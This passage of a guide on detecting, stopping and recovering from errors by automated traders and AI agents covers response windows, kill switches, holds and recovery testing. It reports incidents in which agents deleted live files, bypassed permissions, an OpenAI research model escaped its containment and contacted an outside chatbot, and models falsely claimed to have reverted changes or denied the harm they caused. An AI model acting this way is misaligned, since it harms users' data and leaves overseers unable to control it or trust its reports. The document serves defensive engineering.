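Knight's final loss of $460 million averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes the orders ran. When they stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It still had to get out of these positions.

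### Why the trades stood

Knight couldn't simply hand the shares back, because every trade had another party who had bought or sold in good faith and might have traded again since. Cancelling the trades would have passed Knight's loss on to them. It would also have discouraged others from trading when prices move strangely, because they couldn't have counted on their trades being final.

Exchanges cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those at prices far from the normal one. For errors affecting 20 or more stocks, the rules at the time set the threshold at a 30% difference. Most of the prices were less extreme, so the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. The SEC counts 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, none of the trades was restorable, because outsiders had already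 acted on them.

### The recovery window as an inequality

When harm builds up gradually, there may be no single moment at which recovery becomes impossible. A designer then has to decide how much harm is unacceptable and estimate how soon an error could cause it. Let W be that time, D the time to detect the error, C the time to choose a response and S the time the stop takes to work. The response is fast enough if

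D + C + S < W

If harm grows at a steady rate r and the company can accept a loss of H, the time it has to respond, W, is H/r. If Knight had been willing to lose $10 million, it would have had 59 seconds. It detected the problem quickly, so it spent most of the 45 minutes choosing a response and making it work.

Agents can leave people even less time to stop an error. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation from September 2026 that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The allegation comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online.

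InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives more of the developer's account. Claude Code had instructions to work on copies and leave the original files alone. It finished ten tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were actually links to the live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent didn't recognise the links and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the contents and history stored in the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This was more candid than many agents' reports, but the deletion had already finished.

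If the agent worked at a steady pace, it deleted 468 live files a second. The table shows how much harm a response would have prevented in this case and at Knight, assuming the harm grew evenly.

| Time from error to stop | Live files lost | Knight's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | About 470 | $0.2 million |
| 5 seconds | About 2,300 | $0.9 million |
| 30 seconds | About 14,000 | $5.1 million |
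| 103 seconds | 48,218 | $17.5 million |
| 45 minutes | 48,218 | $460 million |

Even someone watching the screen is unlikely to respond within 30 seconds, because they first have to realise that the files are the wrong ones.

### Errors that people discover weeks later

A fast stop doesn't help if nobody knows about the error. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, it filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October, 81 days later. It is unclear how much of that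 time passed before Anthropic noticed.

The tip seems to have done little harm, because the police found it marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them. If it had reached an investigator, it could have wasted police time within a day or two. Stopping the model seconds after it submitted the form wouldn't have withdrawn the tip, and someone would still have had to find the error and tell the police. For errors like this, the designer should concentrate on reducing D. For example, the harness could list every form an agent submits to an outside organisation, and a person could check the list each day.

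### Limits that work without a person

Software can respond to fast errors on its own if someone has set limits in advance. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required Knight to have such limits. Under the rule, brokers need controls that block orders beyond preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch orders that look wrong in price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

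Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit within a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Its staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Elsewhere in the company, one trading group did have automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

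A limit on the total position also works whatever the cause of the error. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly generated price quotes from test data. It fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its controls could stop wrong orders from other systems.

The Market Access Rule was in force at Knight but didn't prevent the loss. In its compliance review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC's case against Knight was its first enforcement action under the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the loss.

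For an agent, a designer can limit the rate of actions, total spending and exposure, which is the amount at risk at any one time. Suppose each action can do at most v of harm, and people take T minutes to notice and stop a series of bad actions. If the agent can take at most k actions a minute, the loss is at most kvT. To keep it within H, the designer needs

k ≤ H/(vT)

An agent that issues refunds of up to $200 should be limited to two a minute if people respond to an error within 15 minutes and the company can accept a loss of $6,000. A backlog of 600 refunds would then take five hours. A spending limit of $6,000 wouldn't slow the agent, but would stop it after 30 refunds of $200, even if all of them were right.

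Simple count limits work less well when the legitimate task is large. In the 48,000-file case, the agent had about 7,300 files to delete, so any lower limit would have interrupted correct work. A limit of 8,000 would have stopped the deletion after about 15 seconds. If the agent was deleting live and unneeded files in a constant ratio, about 6,900 of those 8,000 files would have been live. A better rule would have followed any links to find each file's real location and blocked every deletion outside the test folder, which could have saved all the live files.

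### Price bands and kill switches

Exchanges have their own protections, which work even if a broker's controls fail. Since 2013, American exchanges have used price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies' shares and wider for many others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

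Price bands prevent trades at extreme prices that exchanges might otherwise have to cancel. They would probably have helped Knight less, because it bought and sold far too many shares, often at fairly ordinary prices. An agent could cause the same problem by issuing thousands of refunds, each within the limit for a single refund.

Pauses also have drawbacks. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders arrive at a new price but increased volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. On 24 August 2015, when the market fell sharply at the opening, there were 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, according to SEC staff. The pauses made it harder for traders to value funds that held the affected shares.

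A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Several exchanges introduced kill switches after Knight's failure, and since 2018 European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held whatever it had bought before using one. It can also stop orders unrelated to the error. The faulty router handled roughly 1% of American share trading, compared with about 10% for Knight as a whole, so blocking the entire firm would have interrupted many such orders. Few public figures seem to exist on how often firms use kill switches, or how often they use them unnecessarily.

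### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

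OpenAI now has a central system for stopping its research models, described in its *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is one of the safeguards covered in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In the September incident, a halt this fast would have ended the run within about 19 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had decided immediately. Detection would have taken most of that time, so an instant halt would have made little difference.

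*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how OpenAI's Control Room works. Each time a research job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The software stores recent permissions temporarily, so it can take up to 35 seconds to register that someone has withdrawn one. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The system covers research, while OpenAI's public services have separate controls.

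Halting a model's output doesn't necessarily stop what the model has already started. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the 48,000-file deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written, and a script can keep deleting files after the model stops. The harness therefore has to stop any scripts, subagents, scheduled jobs and automatic retries, and revoke the agent's credentials so that other services reject its requests.

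### Delays and holds

A designer can make W longer instead of speeding up the response. A soft delete does this for data, and a hold does it for payments, messages and other actions that leave the system. For example, the harness could hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, or send its supplier payments only at the end of the day.

Some holds end automatically, so, like a soft delete, they help only if someone notices the error in time. Others last until a person releases them, which makes them approval requests that people may grant without reading.

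Holds delay correct actions too. A customer may have to wait a day for a refund, and a hold on blocking a stolen card would give the thief more time. Designers can limit these delays by holding only large payments or payments to new recipients. They should also exempt urgent protective actions, provided the agent can't get around the hold by labelling other actions as urgent.

### False alarms

Automatic stops also interrupt correct work. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and the stop wrongly triggers on about 1 in 1,000 of them, staff will see about five false alarms a day. If the agent makes a serious error once in 100 days, that is about 500 false alarms for every real one, and staff may start restarting the agent without checking why it stopped.

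The designer could require two signals before stopping the agent, such as an unusual rate of deletions and a drop in the number of customer records. If each signal gives a false alarm once in 1,000 actions and the signals err independently, both will give one together about once in a million actions, or once every 200 days. But if each catches 90% of serious errors, requiring both catches only 81%. Waiting for the second signal also lengthens D.

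Another option is to start with a mild response. The harness could slow the agent down at the first signal, pause it at the second and revoke its credentials only if a person confirms the problem or the harm keeps growing. Price bands work similarly, since trading pauses only if the price doesn't recover within 15 seconds. But if an agent can delete hundreds of files a second, the harness should pause it at the first signal.

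The stopping system can also break down. If OpenAI's Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests from the research jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This is sensible for research, which can usually wait. A company whose agent answers urgent customer calls would need people ready to take over, or a simpler system to keep the service running.

### Stops that leave work half done

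Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database by deleting each one from the old database and then writing it to the new one. If the harness stops the agent between the two steps, one record will be in neither database. If the agent writes first, a stop will leave that record in both, which is easier to fix. It would be safer still to copy all the records, check them and switch the service over before deleting anything. In UndoBench, recovery rules did worst when a fault interrupted an action partway through.

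The harness can also wait for the agent to finish the current record before stopping it, but this makes S longer. The wait is at most two seconds if each record takes two seconds, but it could be 40 minutes if the agent moves all the customers in a single 40-minute operation. Designers should therefore divide long jobs into short steps that are safe to stop between. The harness should stop a mistaken deletion immediately, however, to save whatever is left.

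Some unfinished work keeps causing losses after the agent stops. Knight still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions when its router stopped trading, and their value could change while the firm tried to close them. As with a stuck cancellation, a person needs to take over such commitments as soon as the agent stops.

The harness should keep a record outside the agent's context of what the agent has finished, what it was doing and which commitments remain open, so that work can resume after the agent is stopped. Whoever takes over should compare this record with the live system before restarting the agent, because the agent's last action may have taken effect without being recorded.

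## Testing that recovery works

Backups, rollbacks and emergency stops run only when something has gone wrong, so a defect in one of them can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when its research model got online in September 2026. Ordinary tests rarely reveal such defects, because they measure how an agent performs while everything around it works. In UndoBench, for example, two commercial models completed most normal runs but recovered from few of the faults when using simple retries. A designer therefore has to cause errors on purpose, usually in a copy of the system, and measure what happens next.

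### Restore drills

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 confirmed that it had lost the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The case is poor evidence about agents because TV4 investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

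TV4's loss of an edited season is better evidence about backups than about AI agents, because the backup failed regardless of who or what deleted the edit. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

In a restore drill, staff rehearse a recovery by restoring a recent backup to a separate system, with only the people and credentials that would be available in an emergency. They time the process and check that the result works. For a television edit, this means opening the project and playing an episode, because a project file can be intact while the video it refers to is missing.

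Suppose a backup system breaks at random about once every two years, and nobody notices until the next drill. The company would have no working backup about 21% of the time with yearly drills, and about 2% of the time with monthly drills. Staff should also run a drill after any change to the backup system.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a chosen fault at a chosen moment to see how a system responds. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models using software that sat between the models and their tools and could alter one tool result during a task. In some trials, the model received an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it received a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

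The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the simulated systems produced some errors themselves. If reports unrelated to an injected fault were just as common in the wrong-value trials, the agents detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Telling the agents to check every result didn't improve detection.

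Recovery rates need a baseline. Kraishan counted a task as recovered if it ended in the same state as the same model's fault-free run, but two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

A tester also has to confirm that the fault happened. In 226 of the 1,536 trials meant to contain a fault, none occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Kraishan excluded these trials, which would otherwise have made recovery look easier. Each fault occurred only once, so retrying could work. Some other benchmarks include permanent faults, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes, and those force an agent to find another way to do the task or stop.

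Engineers can use the same method to test a repair. In Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* (2026), software records a normal run, replays it with one tool result changed, and then replays the same fault with a proposed fix in place. With automatic retries, the weakest of five agents properly handled all 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3. No fix helped much with out-of-date data, such as a 2011 census figure presented as India's current population.

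These experiments change what a tool reports. To test recovery from damage, a team has to cause some, for example by deleting bookings from a copy of the database without telling staff which ones. Any test on the live service should be small enough to stay within the service's error budget.

### Choosing which failures to inject

Users' reports are a good source of realistic examples of damage for recovery tests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues about AI coding tools from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. They rated 326 of them (60%) as high or critical severity, and 170 involved data loss.

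An issue could belong to several categories. The largest were violations of a user's instructions (221 issues), destructive operations (134) and bypassed permissions (100). The most common cause, assigned to 244 issues, was that the agent put its main task ahead of the user's explicit limits. In 141, it treated passwords or security-critical files like ordinary data, and in 136 it acted on a mistaken understanding of the system.

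A team can turn these categories into recovery tests.

| Reported failure | Issues | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive operation | 134 | Delete known records from a copy and check which ones come back |
| Forgotten context | 89 | Remove an instruction from the agent's context and check whether the harness restores it |
| False claim to have done something | 86 | Ask the agent to undo a change, then compare the files with the originals |
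| Damaged working environment | 24 | Break a required setting and time the return to a working system |
| Oversized cloud resources | 2 | Start an expensive test database and time the spending alert |

The third test copies a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a configuration file against instructions and then wrongly claimed to have reverted it. Frequency alone is a bad guide to what to test. The last category is rare, but in one of its two cases the developer noticed only after six months, when the bill had reached $2,400.

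The counts also can't show how often agents fail, because the study has no record of tasks that went well or failures that nobody reported, and companies seldom post their internal incidents on GitHub. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the issues, but people may use agents for those jobs more often. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this, but they also write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy. A collection of failures can't establish that claim, though it is plausible. The causes of the failures are also uncertain, because reviewers usually had only the user's description.

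### Rebuilding real incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the cause named in an incident report could have produced the harm. Its system, ROGUE-AI, gathered 253 reports and checked them against the most detailed sources it could find. The report of the television deletion was one of two reports that conflicted with their sources. ROGUE-AI then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Of the 72 incidents in its catalogue that had harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker.

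Each replication puts an agent in a simulated system that contains the hazard blamed in the incident report. Nearly all have a matched control without the hazard. For the Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a bug in an application whose tests wipe the production database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Before any model runs, a reckless script must cause harm in the incident version but not in the control. After each session, a program checks the system for harm.

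Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and at most 1% of control sessions. In 57 of the 108 replications, at least one of these models repeated the harm. The paper's figure of 89% also counts replications that reproduced the harm only with older or weaker models, or only after revisions.

Incident reports leave out many details, so a replication's result may depend on how its builder filled the gaps. As a check, another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. In the first versions, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 33 incident sessions and none of 63 control sessions. In the new ones, it caused harm in 11 of 30 and none of 60. The totals are close, but for only 6 of the 11 incidents did the harm recur in both versions or in neither. A team that cares about one particular incident should build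 several versions of it.

ROGUE-AI also tested defences taken from the reports or from vendors' fixes. For some of these defences, the researchers then changed the form of the harmful action to see whether the defence still worked. The table gives total results across all five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
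| Checks on tool calls, such as spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The rows cover different replications, so small differences between them mean little. The perfect score for confirmation is misleading, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required. Real people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

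Warnings helped when they were specific. In the replications where models most often caused harm, a note after each tool result stated the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), compared with 58% when the note left out the consequence. The other four models improved less, and some still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. Someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and one practical use of replications is to find these hazards.

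These experiments measure whether harm occurs, but not whether anyone recovers from it. A team can extend them by letting a harmful session continue and timing the response. The team shouldn't rely on the agent to report the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49.

### What to record

A recovery test should produce at least six measurements.

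| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of errors detected | Injected errors that staff, software or the agent reported, divided by all injected errors |
| Time to detection | Time from the error to the first report of it |
| Time to restoration | Time from the error until the service passes its checks again |
| Data lost | Valid records that are still missing or wrong after restoration |
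| Duplicate effects | Extra charges, messages or other actions, counted at the service that received them |
| Harm to others' later work | Valid changes made after the error that the restoration removed or altered |

Detection rates have to include the errors that were never detected. If a team injects 20 errors and detects 12 within ten minutes and 4 later, its ten-minute detection rate is 60% (12 of 20), not 75% (12 of 16). To measure harm to later work, someone has to keep making legitimate changes during the test.

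The team should report each type of failure separately, because quick recovery from many small errors can hide one type that nobody detects. It should also run the same checks when there is no fault, to count false alarms.

### How much a clean result proves

If a system fails in a share p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

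p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

At 95% confidence, no failures in 63 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 4.6%. At that rate, an agent that performs 200 similar tasks a day would fail about nine times daily. A year of successful monthly restore drills is consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, far more restore drills than any company will run. A second backup on a separate system is a more practical protection.

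The formula assumes the trials are independent. The 63 control sessions in ROGUE-AI used one model and covered only 11 incidents. If sessions based on the same incident always ended the same way, the 63 sessions would amount to 11 trials, and the limit would rise to 24%. The right limit is probably between 24% and the figure for 63 independent trials. New scenarios therefore add more evidence than repeats of old ones.

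Those control sessions also lacked the hazard. Their clean result helps show that the hazard caused the harm, but it is little evidence of how careful the agent is. For an acceptance test, the useful clean results come from sessions with the hazard present, and even these apply only to the model tested. In the Replit replication, GPT-5.6-luna didn't wipe the database in any of 60 repeated sessions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped it in one of three.

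Tests with only a few sessions can miss common failures. In another replication, GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in 1 of 3 sessions, then in 12 of 30 when the researchers repeated the test. If the true rate were 40%, a three-session test would show no unapproved edits 22% of the time.

### Acceptance checklist

Before an agent gets access to a live system, the person responsible should ask for the following evidence:

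- Staff can restore the data. Evidence: a record of a restore drill from the past month, with the time taken and a check of the contents.
- Errors come to light in time. Evidence: a log of injected errors, including ones that produce no error message, with the detection time for each and the false alarms from fault-free runs.
- Restoration preserves other people's work. Evidence: a comparison from a test in which colleagues kept making changes after the error.
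- Retries don't repeat actions. Evidence: the receiving services' own records after tests with lost confirmations and delayed requests.
- The emergency stop works. Evidence: a timed test after which no script is still running and other services reject the agent's credentials.
- The agent can't destroy the backups. Evidence: refused deletion requests against a test backup with the same permissions, using every credential the agent can reach.
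- Known incidents don't recur. Evidence: replications with the hazard present, with the number of independent scenarios and the highest failure rate the results allow.
- The results apply to the current system. Evidence: test records that name the same versions of the model, harness and tools as the ones in use.
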